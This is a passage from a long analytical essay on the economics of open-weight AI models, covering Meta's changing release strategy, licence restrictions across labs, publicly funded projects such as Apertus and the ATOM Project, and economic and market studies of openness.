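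The letter that Nvidia helped launch had 235 names by 2 August, up from earlier versions, by Willison's count. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI joined on the expanded list that Microsoft posted. The August version also includes Google, Amazon, SpaceX, the chipmakers AMD and Intel, and hosting companies such as Together AI and Groq.

### Zuckerberg's essay

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August, Mark Zuckerberg argues that safety depends on a balance of power. He says that if only one person had a superhumanly capable lawyer, they could win cases they deserved to lose, whereas giving everyone such a lawyer would make the courts fairer than they are now. He also argues that widely available AI would improve cybersecurity by helping people find and repair weaknesses in every system.

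Zuckerberg therefore thinks it would be most dangerous for leading labs to keep powerful models for themselves, because no one else would have a system able to check theirs. Meta's independent directors are to check his own judgement too, by approving the safety criteria for releases and reviewing whether each model meets them.

He accepts that defenders need an advantage over attackers. He wants labs to give the government unfinished versions of new models during training and lend it engineers so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets the finished model. Like Amodei, he supports export controls on chips and opposes cutting Americans off from foreign open-weight models. He wants looser American rules on training data and distillation so that domestic models can compete.

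The lawyer example works because each side's lawyer can answer the other's in front of a judge. The two sides are not evenly matched in this way in Amodei's example of a pandemic weapon. Zuckerberg is less confident about biology, and proposes controlling dangerous materials, speeding up the approval of treatments, and changing strategy if harmful cases appear. Changing strategy at that point could be too late if the first case were a pandemic.

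Much of the essay also supports wide access rather than open weights. Meta could give billions of people a free assistant while keeping the model private, and that is a large part of its plan. Releasing the weights matters for a further aim, which is to prevent any company, including Meta, from controlling what people can do with AI. Zuckerberg's only promise toward that aim is to resume releasing "some open source models".

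The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that critics derided the essay as fantastical. PPC Land notes that the 6,542-word essay never mentions advertising, Meta's main source of income. Nolan suggests that Meta was also trying to reassure investors and regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. These motives are a reason to look at which models Meta has released, though they do not make the essay's arguments wrong.

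### Meta's changes of course

In 2024, the year after Meta released the first Llama models, Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", and a year later he was writing about the risks of superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). In between, Llama 4 had embarrassed Meta, which later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise the model's benchmark scores (Fortune, 2026).

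In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, a closed model that powered its own assistant and that selected outsiders could try through a private API preview. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that independent tests showed Meta narrowing the gap with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta thus stopped publishing its main model's weights just as that model became competitive.

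Meta began releasing model weights again on the day Zuckerberg published his essay. It released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a laptop, under the Apache 2.0 license. Meta had trained Muse Glimmer by distillation from the closed Muse Spark. It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports that on 12 October Meta announced two new closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, and claimed that they rivalled the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Three days later Meta released Muse Spark Open. This was no longer Meta's best model, so releasing it gave away less.

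Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, says the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, he expects developers in China to use the open model and welcomes this.

In his essay, Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", which is a commercial reason for keeping Wonder closed. That decision is hard to reconcile with his worry about labs that keep their strongest systems to themselves. Meta does let people use the Wonder models through its services, but it decides what they may do with them.

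### What the licences protect

The MIT licence is about as permissive as Apache 2.0, though only Apache 2.0 includes an explicit patent licence. DeepSeek releases its models on MIT-style terms, so any cloud company can sell access to them without paying DeepSeek. Other developers have added conditions to their licences.

| Model | Main condition | Loss the developer is trying to prevent |
|---|---|---|
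| DeepSeek's models | MIT-style terms | None |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Kimi K2 | Very large products must display its name | Public credit |
| Kimi K3 | Same display rule, and large hosts need an agreement | Credit and hosting income |
| Muse Spark Open | Large hosts need a commercial licence | Hosting income |
| MiniMax M2.7 | All commercial users need written permission and must display its name | Credit and most commercial income |
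| GLM-5.3 | Restrictions on very large firms, and a review | Control over powerful uses |

Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 already had the $20 million revenue limit for hosts that K3.1 Pro has. The limit applies to all the revenue of a host and its affiliates, including revenue unrelated to Kimi, and a host above it needs an agreement with Moonshot before using the model for any commercial purpose. A cloud company above the limit would therefore need Moonshot's consent even to use K3 in its own customer service, however small its model-hosting business, while a large bank that does not sell access to models would not. Interconnected calls the limit "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

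The display rule has a much higher threshold. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must show the name "Kimi K3" prominently. This costs the product's owner no money, but it prevents a large application from running on Moonshot's work without its customers knowing.

Meta's restriction on Muse Spark Open also starts at $20 million a year and applies to companies that offer the model or its outputs through an API. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that developers may still use the model for distillation. Meta appears to worry more about cloud companies reselling the model than about start-ups training their own models on its outputs.

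MiniMax puts more restrictions on small companies. It calls its M2.7 licence "MIT-style", but the licence allows free use only for non-commercial purposes such as research and personal experiments. BestHub reports that commercial use includes any deployment of a fine-tuned version, and that Ollama, a company that helps people run models, needed a commercial licence before it could offer M2.7 in its cloud. A two-person business can download M2.7 as easily as DeepSeek's model, but it needs MiniMax's permission to build a product on it.

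Z.ai was concerned instead that GLM-5.3 could be used for hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The model's licence also includes a security review whose scope Z.ai decides. noze's *GLM-5.3* advises Italian companies that they can otherwise treat the terms much like those of the MIT licence, and that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash carries the ordinary MIT licence. The review may help Z.ai refuse a worrying corporate customer or defend its reputation, but it will not stop a criminal who has the weights and ignores the licence.

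### Whether companies will stay open

Critics of commercial openness object that it lasts only while it suits the company, and Moonshot AI's licences support them. The K2 licence of July 2025 added only the display rule to the MIT text. A year later the K3 licence introduced the revenue gate, and Willison (2026) notes that Moonshot no longer calls the licence "modified MIT". Z.ai likewise moved from a permissive licence for GLM-5.2 to the conditions on GLM-5.3.

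One would expect this of companies that publish weights to get noticed. An unknown developer gains a lot when a large cloud company hosts its model. Once customers know the developer's name, hosting brings it less publicity and may take away paying customers, so success weakens its reason for being open. Nvidia's reason should last longer, because cheap models help it for as long as it sells chips.

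Users do not need any one company to keep releasing weights. People who downloaded K2 can keep using it under K2's terms. While Meta was keeping Muse Spark closed, Moonshot and Z.ai continued to publish weights, and Amazon later joined them. Companies have also loosened restrictions as well as tightened them. Google dropped its custom licence for Gemma 4, and Alibaba published weights for Qwen 3.8-Max after first keeping it closed.

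Open projects can also outlive the business plans behind them. Spolsky describes how Netscape gave away its web browser to sell server software, then released the browser's code. AOL bought Netscape and dropped the server business, but kept paying for the browser because cheap browsers helped it sell entertainment.

An abandoned model is harder to keep developing than an abandoned browser. Programmers can improve a browser a little at a time, but a new frontier model requires another expensive training run. Users of open weights can count on keeping the models they have and can reasonably expect some company to have a motive for releasing more, but they can't be sure of getting the next version of the model they built their product around.

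## The case for publicly funded and pooled open models

Users could more safely count on an open model having a next version if its funder had nothing to sell. In his Harvard lecture, Lambert lists one commercial reason why people want open models and three others: scientific progress, fear that too few people will control AI, and the free-software movement's older belief that users should control their own computing. He says his own motive is scientific, and adds that open models were a distinctive career path for someone who wasn't an AI insider.

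### Science, independence and power

Willison points out that Ai2 publishes the data and training process for its Olmo models, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. If a model keeps producing an odd claim, a researcher can look through the checkpoints to see roughly when it first appeared, then search the training data for a cause. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released its Pythia models in a range of sizes in 2023 so that people could study what changes as models get larger.

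Companies' open-weight models already support a lot of research, and Lambert's list of important research models includes Llama and Qwen. But answering some research questions also requires the training data. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model is trained on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers have done most of this work on Qwen, according to Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* (2025), the founding text of a campaign by Lambert. Without Qwen's training data, they can't easily tell whether the model learned to solve a problem or had already seen it.

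Independence matters most to people whom companies have little reason to serve. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, cites a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. He writes of this and similar projects, "They own it, and that is the whole idea." Governments want similar independence. The Swiss universities behind Apertus want an alternative to commercial models, and Lambert's campaign wants Americans to rely less on Chinese ones, partly because of worries about backdoors and censorship. But if every country trains its own model, countries will pay for much the same work many times over.

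The argument about concentrated power also applies to people who never use an open model. If three companies own every good model, they can raise prices, forbid uses they dislike or cut off a customer, and a government can do the same by pressuring those companies. An open model that anyone can run limits this power because customers can switch to it. Lambert asks, "How can we trust one group to govern this technology safely?" SUPSI (2026), a Swiss university of applied sciences, advertised a talk on a public response to the concentration of AI development in private companies, given by Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus.

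Customers will switch only to a model that can do their work, so the alternative has to be fairly good. They also need chips to run it, and a few companies control most of those. Amodei's greater fear is another difficulty, because a very powerful open model would be available to authoritarian governments as well as everyone else.

Public funding also gives the state some influence over what a model does. A presentation from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS, 2026) lists alignment with "Swiss values" among the project's aims. Other governments might choose worse values. Full openness gives some protection, because outsiders can inspect the principles the developers used and fine-tune the model to follow different ones.

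### Who pays for a public good

A public good is something that people can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop them from using. Street lighting is a common example. A model's weights are close to a public good if the licence is permissive, but the computing power needed to run the model is not.

Suppose a model costs 100 to train and three firms would each gain 40 from it. Together they would gain 120, so the model is worth training, but no firm will pay 100 to gain 40. If they split the cost equally, each pays about 33 and gains nearly 7 after its share. A firm that let the other two pay would do better, because it would keep its whole 40. But the other two would have to pay 50 each for something worth 40 to each of them, so they would drop the project.

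Three firms can solve this with a contract in which each promises to pay if the others do, though they may still haggle over their shares. If one firm claims to gain only 25 and offers only that, the others must pay 37.5 each, which is still slightly better for them than having no model. Agreement is much harder with thirty firms. Any three of them could pay for the model and come out ahead, so each firm would rather let three others pay.

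A closed developer avoids the problem by charging for access. It could charge the three firms 35 each and collect 105, which covers the training cost. But that price excludes a school that would gain only 10, even though letting it use the weights would add nothing to the training cost. A company that would gain more than 100 by itself, as a chipmaker might, can pay for an open model alone, even if the other users contribute nothing.

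Governments can make everyone contribute through taxes, but only within their own borders. AI Singapore used the Swiss-funded Apertus as a base for one version of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, welcomes this as a sign that the model is working as intended, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026). A finance minister might be less pleased that Swiss taxpayers are funding benefits for other countries.

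### What the projects share

The main projects differ in what their participants contribute and in how much they have produced.

| Project | What participants pool | Who provides the main resources | Results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Researchers, computing and some user feedback | Swiss public institutions | Versions 1 and 1.5; version 2.0 planned for 2027 |
| Nemotron Coalition | Data, tests, expertise and a base model | Nvidia | First Nemotron 4 model due in early 2027 |
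| ATOM Project | Signatures and offers of help | Nobody yet; it is a campaign | A plan and a study of adoption, but no model |
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | Computing, data, software and models | US government | Wider access for researchers |

ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS train Apertus on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. They released the first version in September 2025, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and version 1.5 in July 2026. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the newer version can also process images and audio. A large part of the project's resources is computing time that other Swiss scientists could have used, and Lavrovsky acknowledges that people disagree about how to divide that time.

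The project also seeks money from companies. CSCS offers them memberships, long-term research partnerships and donation plans. Members get events, publicity and access to experts, so they have a reason to pay even though the model is free. The telecoms company Swisscom is a strategic partner.

Apertus's developers also need to know how people use the model, which is hard to learn from downloads. The Swiss company Proton has therefore agreed to share feedback volunteered by users of its assistant, Lumo, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

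Nvidia launched the Nemotron Coalition on 16 March 2026 with Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Mistral, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines. Nvidia and Mistral were to use Nvidia's cloud to build the first base model, a model with general training that others can adapt (Nvidia, 2026). The other members would help improve it. Cursor, for example, promised tests drawn from real programming work, and Sarvam offered its experience with Indian languages.

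These contributions are much cheaper than a training run, and each member has a selfish reason to make one. If Cursor supplies the programming tests, the shared model will probably get better at the work Cursor's customers do. A company that stays out can still use the finished model, but it has less influence over what the model is good at.

Nvidia's launch announcement gives no budget and describes no governing board or voting rights. Nvidia provides the computing and puts its brand on the models, so it presumably has the final say. Members' interests can also change. For example, SpaceX, which has its own Grok models, bought Cursor's parent five months after the launch.

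On 1 December Nvidia said that Nemotron 4 Super, the first model in the new family, would arrive in early 2027, and claimed that it would generate text five times faster. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* points out that outsiders cannot check the speed claim until the model is released. The article also reports that the coalition has gained two cybersecurity partners and six software and data partners. The Indian Express' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* relays an unconfirmed report that the largest version will have at least a trillion weights. The coalition has yet to show that its members can build a better model together than Nvidia would have built alone.

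Lambert launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) in August 2025, when Chinese models were overtaking American ones among people who adapt open weights. More than 40% of the new fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face each month were based on Qwen, while Llama's share had fallen from almost 50% to 15% in under a year. He called for at least one American lab with 10,000 or more leading chips and a mandate to release its models. In a later version of the project's website, the goal is multiple labs.

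Lambert estimated that access to 10,000 chips would cost $100 million or more, according to Slashdot. He was trying to persuade companies, charities and government agencies to pay, and said he was not raising the money himself. Since then, the campaign has published useful data on the adoption of about 1,500 open models in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). Meta and Amazon have released the weights of large American models, but for their own reasons. The campaign has not yet found anyone to pay for the fully open frontier model it prefers.

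NAIRR, a public programme, gives American researchers access to computing and other resources. Lambert supports it but doubts that it can produce a leading model, because it spreads its resources widely. Suppose a training run needs 10,000 chips for two months. If a programme divides those chips equally among a hundred teams, each team would need almost seventeen years to do the same run. The hundred teams may do more useful science in total, but none will train a model to rival Kimi or Claude.

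Open-model developers know that their efforts are scattered. About 50 initiatives and organisations met in Geneva in July 2025, according to EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*. EPFL's *Open-Source LLM Builders Summit* reports that participants at a second meeting, in Lausanne, discussed how to work together without losing "diversity and healthy competition". Sharing a base model, as the Swiss and Singaporeans have done, requires less agreement than sharing a budget.

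### How far behind they are

Mozilla's September 2026 report compares open-weight and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. On 1 September, the best open-weight model was three points behind the best closed one and cost 60% as much. The top four models were closed and the next four had open weights. On a similar index from the research group Epoch AI, the gap was five points, compared with an average of eight, or about four months of progress. Open-weight and closed developers have both released stronger models since.

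Mozilla gives no score for a fully open model on either index, so the comparison relies on rougher evidence. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products with Apertus, estimates that the first version of Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at release. This is one engineer's judgement, but his company has no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap. If he is roughly right, Apertus was much further behind than the best open-weight models usually are.

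On the project's home page, *Apertus*, the Swiss AI Initiative says the model is competitive with the top open models of the same size. But Swissinfo reports that the original 70-billion-weight version scored well behind open-weight models of similar size in the team's own benchmarks, particularly in programming, mathematics and reasoning. The claim is more plausible for performance in languages other than English, because the developers drew about 40% of the training data from them and included more than 1,800 languages in total.

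Open developers are limited by data as well as money. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore says that truly open developers are unlikely to use some kinds of data, and that this makes their models less capable. Apertus relies on public data that others can check, and tries to respect copyright and website owners' opt-outs. A larger budget would buy more computing, but the project could use the excluded data only if it paid for licences that allowed publication as well as training.

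### Whether good enough is enough

One objection to all these projects is that they can't keep up with what companies spend. The $100 million Lambert first asked for seems possible to raise. OpenAI takes in that much about every twelve hours, at the unconfirmed annual rate of $70 billion that Axios reported. But leading models have grown since he asked. In August 2025 Lambert thought a leading open model needed roughly 200 billion to 600 billion weights, or somewhat more. Fifteen months later Kimi K3.1 Pro had 2.8 trillion. A government that approved the money in 2025 and opened its lab in 2027 would be relying on an outdated estimate of what a leading model requires.

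Schlag answers that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". A model used for translation does not need to be the best in the world at mathematics. The canton of Ticino has decided to use Apertus for administrative documents, including migration files that must be kept confidential and handled in several languages. The Basel news site Bajour runs it locally to prepare political news and search years of parliamentary transcripts. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, who told Swissinfo "We're not doing charity", says his company often prefers Apertus for translation between Switzerland's national languages.

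Other users are less satisfied. The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus in a service that answers residents' questions about the city. Liip found version 1.5 more helpful than the first version but still too likely to give answers that its sources did not support. It had not used the model for clients. One answer, about Zurich's population, was wrong partly because the search software had picked an outdated source. Artificialy says that Apertus lags behind other open-weight models at agentic work, where much of the recent progress has been.

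A public model also has to compete with free ones from companies. Ticino could run Qwen or gpt-oss on its own computers and keep its files just as private. Apertus needs an advantage, such as better Romansh or training data that a lawyer can inspect. It seems to have one in a few areas, which is a decent result for a research project but far from a general alternative to commercial AI.

How good the model must be also depends on why people want it. Ticino needs accurate translations, which an old model will still provide next year. Many scientific experiments work well on small models, but researchers studying the newest abilities need a model that has them. Limiting the power of the leading companies requires a much better model, because one that is two years behind is not a real alternative for their most ambitious customers. So Schlag's answer works for Ticino but not for Lambert's larger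 aim, which is why the ATOM Project asks for models at the frontier.

Better evidence would come from people comparing models on a fixed set of real jobs without knowing which was which. They could test the best fully open model against the best open-weight model that runs on the same hardware, using translations from Ticino, questions from Liip and some agentic tasks, and repeat the test with each major release. If the fully open model can do a growing share of the jobs, modest public funding may be enough. Downloads are a poor substitute for this test, since Apertus has had more than four million but Lavrovsky knows of only about 70 outside deployments. Training a version of Apertus with several times the computing power and the same data rules would also help. If it caught up with open-weight models of its size, the main obstacle would be money, which pooling can provide. Otherwise, the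 projects would have to decide how much openness about data they were willing to give up.

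## When releasing weights pays

A university can publish a model without asking whether it will make money. A company has to compare what it would gain from releasing the weights with what it would lose. Release pays when

G × g > M × s + R

All the amounts are yearly:

- G is the profit that release adds elsewhere in the business, for example from chips, cloud computing or support.
- g is how far shared tools multiply that profit. If they make no difference, g is 1.
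- M is the margin from closed access, meaning the fees minus the cost of running the model and selling it.
- s is the share of M that the developer loses when it releases the weights.
- R is what misuse, liability and lost secrets cost the developer.

Training costs do not affect whether releasing weights pays, because the developer has already spent that money when it decides. Harm to other people counts only if courts, regulators or customers make the developer pay for it, so a release can be profitable and still do more harm than good.

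The three developers below are invented. The figures are in millions of dollars a year, with g = 1, s = 0.6 and R = 0.

| Developer | M | G | Margin lost (M × s) | Result of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API seller | 1,000 | 150 | 600 | −450 |
| Chip maker | 50 | 300 | 30 | +270 |
| Entrant laboratory | 300 | 200 | 180 | +20 |

The API seller would break even only if it kept 85% of its margin after release or earned four times as much elsewhere. The chip maker would come out ahead even if it lost its whole margin on access. The entrant's choice is close, because its gain of 20 becomes a loss of 10 if either R is 30 instead of zero or rival hosts take 70% of its margin instead of 60%.

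Real companies in the entrant's position are therefore likely to change their minds about releasing weights more often than Nvidia or Anthropic. They can also try to change the numbers, as Moonshot does by using a revenue-gated licence to reduce s. Shared tools can make a release more or less profitable, since software that helps people build on a model may also help rivals host it cheaply.

This test treats release as a yes-or-no choice and leaves out how prices, rivals and future models respond. Two groups of economists have tried to include some of these responses.

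### Choosing a price and a level of openness

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study an established developer that knows a competitor is coming. Their model, which they revised in November 2026, also includes a customer that builds an application, and the people who use it. The players move in this order:

1. The established developer chooses a high or low fee per use, and a level of openness, η, between zero and a maximum.
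2. The customer decides how much effort, Q, to put into adapting the model. People use the application more when it is better adapted.
3. The competitor arrives with an equally capable model at the low fee. Both developers set their fees and openness for the second period.
4. The customer stays or switches, and then adapts the model it has chosen.

Openness makes adaptation cheaper. In the first period, effort Q costs the customer cQ²/(1 + η), where c is a constant and η is the level of openness, so raising η from 0 to 1 halves the cost of a given effort. The customer then adapts the model more, people use the application more, and the developer collects more fees.

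But what the developer publishes also helps the customer adapt the competitor's model later, so that cost is divided by 1 + η too. If the customer stays, it has already learned how the first developer's model behaves, which divides its cost by 1 + kQ, where k measures how much it learns from use. When the two developers offer the same terms in the second period, the customer stays if kQ is at least as large as η, meaning that its private experience lowers its cost at least as much as the public information would.

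The paper's equations give the following results for one of its sets of example values. The maximum openness is 1.5, and the units are arbitrary.

| Learning, k | Developer's strategy | First fee | First openness | Profit over both periods | Customer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | "Harvest" | 2.5 | 1.50 | 7.8 | Switches |
| 0.20 | "Defend" | 2.5 | 0.33 | 7.9 | Stays |
| 0.25 | "Dominate" | 0.5 | 1.29 | 9.0 | Stays |

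Openness first falls and then rises as the customer's learning gets stronger. When the customer learns little, keeping it would cost the developer too much, so the developer opens fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave. When the customer learns more, it becomes worth keeping, and the developer restricts openness. When learning is stronger still, the developer can be fairly open, charge little, let the customer build up a lot of experience, and still keep it as a customer.

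The simple test misses this pattern if M and s stay fixed. Xu and colleagues show that a moderate hold on customers can make a developer less willing to release, because it gives the developer future income to protect. This can happen even though a stronger hold lowers s, which by itself would favor release.

The paper also finds that compulsory openness can backfire. At k = 0.25, a rule requiring full openness would make the customer leave in the second period. The developer would then have no reason to keep its first fee low, and the customer's first-period effort would fall from 5.1 to 3.1. Its second-period effort would rise from 12.9 to 14.1, because the competitor's model would be easier to adapt. The paper calls it an "openness trap" when the first-period loss exceeds the second-period gain for everyone taken together. With these example values, that happens only in a narrow range,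 when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267. The trap can disappear if the customer's experience also helps with the competitor's model.

A subsidy can similarly backfire. If the government pays part of the customer's fee, the developer may raise the fee by more than the subsidy and publish less. In the theoretical model, merging the developer and the customer removes the reason to restrict openness, because the merged company's application has to use the company's own AI model. Meta is in a somewhat similar position, since it owns applications that use its models.

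These results depend on the two models being equally capable, the competitor's fee staying low, and the customer's experience with one model being of little use with another. The paper also assumes that the customer ignores the second period when choosing its effort. For a decision about weights, the most important assumption is that the developer still sets the price of running its own model after opening it fully. There are no rival hosts, so in terms of the simple test, the developer loses none of its first-period margin by being open. This assumption is plausible under a revenue-gated licence, but not for DeepSeek's permissively licensed models. The paper's openness scale also includes documentation and tools for closed models, so a more open strategy need not mean releasing weights.

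### Releasing one model to improve the next

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) consider a different benefit of openness: a developer can learn from what outsiders do with its model. In their analysis, each developer first chooses how open to be, given the quality of its model, and outside developers then choose which model to build on. The outsiders' fine-tuning recipes, data and bug reports help the original developer improve its next model, which attracts more people.

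In the equations, a model's attractiveness to outside developers depends on its openness, quality and running cost. Openness also indirectly raises the next model's quality, because the company can learn more when more outside developers use the current one. The company should therefore keep opening its model until the cost of a little more openness equals the immediate return plus the expected future return.

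The paper estimates these effects for 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI, using data from July 2023 to October 2025. It counts how many developers on Hugging Face built on each model each month, and scores openness by averaging six items, including the licence, the disclosure of training data and the freedom to fine-tune.

Openness made most models more popular, but the benefit shrank as quality rose. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the estimated effect of openness is 6.453 − 14.923 × quality, which turns negative at about 0.43. The median quality in the sample was 0.169 and the highest was 0.575, so more openness was associated with less adoption for the best models. Jamison and Yu suggest this is because people can't easily run large models themselves, and so benefit less from having permission to do so. Developers also tended to be less open as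 their models approached the frontier.

An extra hundred outside developers was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the next model's quality. This is a large effect, but the estimate comes from 62 pairs of successive models and is significant only at the 10% level. The developers also may not have caused the improvement, because successful companies could both attract more of them and improve their models for other reasons, such as hiring better researchers.

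The main finding is that immediate returns covered less than half of the cost of openness, so the companies must have been counting on future benefits. Of the four main developers, only Alibaba's Qwen had a clearly positive immediate return. The estimates for DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral were indistinguishable from zero.

This split between present and future returns is fragile because the authors had no data on the companies' costs or profits. They inferred the cost of openness by assuming that each company had chosen the level that suited it best, and that each outside developer was immediately worth 2.5 units to it. In the next step, they estimated that immediate value at only 0.03. They report that repeating the two steps until the numbers agreed was numerically unstable.

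The study also doesn't show whether a closed developer should release its weights, because every model in it already had downloadable weights. The models differed in openness only in other ways, such as their licences and data. The study is therefore better evidence about why Meta might choose a looser licence than about why OpenAI keeps GPT closed.

Even so, Jamison and Yu are right that a test based on one year's profit omits later gains. Suppose the entrant laboratory has an R of 30 and so loses 10 in the first year after release. If outsiders' work makes its next model earn 15 more the following year, the release pays over the two years. G has to include such gains. But a closed developer also learns from its users' traffic, so the gain from release is only what the developer learns beyond that, minus what it no longer sees when people run the model elsewhere. Neither paper measures this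 difference.

### What investors seem to expect

Financial markets offer some indirect evidence that open and closed releases have different economic effects. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines US bond yields, the yearly returns investors get from bonds at their current prices, around 23 open-weight and 24 closed releases from late 2022 to 2025. Björkegren is an economist at Columbia University and an advising fellow for Microsoft's AI Economy Institute.

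He measured how yields moved from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, compared with their usual trend. The yield on 30-year US government bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. When he combined both kinds of release, the effect was close to zero.

The difference between the two kinds held up in most of his checks, including when he left out individual releases, but it was not statistically significant in some smaller samples. The rise around open releases, taken alone, was less certain. He found no comparable difference when he grouped the releases by the model's performance or distance from the frontier, or when he compared Chinese open models with others.

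One possible explanation is that open models lead many ordinary companies to borrow money to invest in AI, which pushes yields up. That would benefit companies that sell computing. Björkegren also considers other explanations, including that investors expect faster growth or greater danger from open models, or that the release dates happened to coincide with other news, which is hard to rule out with only 47 releases.

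Bond yields depend on the whole economy, so they can't be used to tell whether Meta made money from Llama. Share prices would be more useful, but those results were too noisy to support a firm conclusion. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open releases than around closed ones, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. If the pattern for Nvidia is real, investors at the time doubted that free models help sell chips. They had similar doubts in January 2025, when Nvidia's shares fell sharply a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model.

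### Prices and usage

Customers' spending is closer to what a developer cares about. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a service that lets applications reach many companies' models through one interface. Frank Nagle works at MIT and the Linux Foundation, which signed the industry letter in favour of open weights. Daniel Yue is at Georgia Tech.

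From May to September 2025, open models handled about 21% of the tokens on OpenRouter but brought in only 4% of the revenue. Weighted by usage, they cost about a sixth as much as closed models and scored about 90% as well on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. In the first half of 2025, an open model matched the best closed model's GPQA score after 13 weeks on average, down from 27 weeks a year earlier.

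In the week of 14 September, customers spent $2.70 million on Anthropic's models through OpenRouter and $76,000 on DeepSeek's, the most spent on any open developer's models. DeepSeek probably earned less than that, because the money went to whichever company hosted the model. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5.

Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where customers had chosen a closed model even though an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. Using open models in those cases would have cut average prices by more than 70%. In an estimated market of $35.1 billion, that is a saving of $24.8 billion for 2025. Other methods gave estimates of the saving from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

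This is a large extrapolation, since OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market. The paper argues that OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, so other customers probably favour closed models even more. But the data leave out companies that run open models on their own machines. The calculation also assumes that a model with a better benchmark score would do the customer's job at least as well.

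A year later, in August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese, according to Mozilla. DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks. These figures cover only traffic that passes through OpenRouter, so they leave out the ChatGPT app, companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and models running on private computers.

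These usage figures also measure tokens and requests, not dollars. If open models handled 70% of tokens at a sixth of the price of closed ones, closed models would still receive 72% of the spending. A developer of open weights can therefore become very popular while most spending on access goes to closed models, and it has to share the rest with other hosts.

### Why customers pay more for closed models

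In an interview with Eastwood (*AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*), Nagle gives several reasons why companies don't use open models more. They build prompts, tests and other software around one model, so changing it costs money even if the new model is cheaper to run. Some worry about reliability, security or regulation, particularly with Chinese models. Others wrongly think, for example, that using an open model makes their data public.

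In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, more developers used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), and half used both, but open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production. Developers most often complained about the cost of computing (27%), followed by security and compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and the difficulty of deployment (23%). Only 17% said that performance was not good enough. Mozilla concludes that open models mainly need better tools, though these won't remove the cost of chips.

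Capability probably matters more than that 17% suggests, because the customers who spend most may have the hardest work to do. Anthropic's Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in an expert-graded test of professional tasks, which under the usual Elo formula means graders would prefer its work about 63% of the time. In a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

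A small difference in reliability can justify a large difference in price. Suppose a task costs $6 with a closed model that succeeds 90% of the time, and $1 with an open model that succeeds 80% of the time. If each failure takes $100 of an engineer's time to fix, the closed model costs $16 per task on average and the open one costs $21. If failures cost little to fix, the open model would be the better choice. This could explain some of the spending that Nagle and Yue regard as avoidable, because a general benchmark does not measure how often a model fails at a particular company's work.

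None of this shows how much a closed developer would lose by releasing its own weights. Customers might stay with Claude because they think it is better than Kimi. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, other hosts could sell Claude too, and those customers would no longer need to pay Anthropic to get it. Some would still stay for Anthropic's support, security or existing contracts, so s would probably be below 1, but we can't tell how far below from the OpenRouter data.

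### The missing margins

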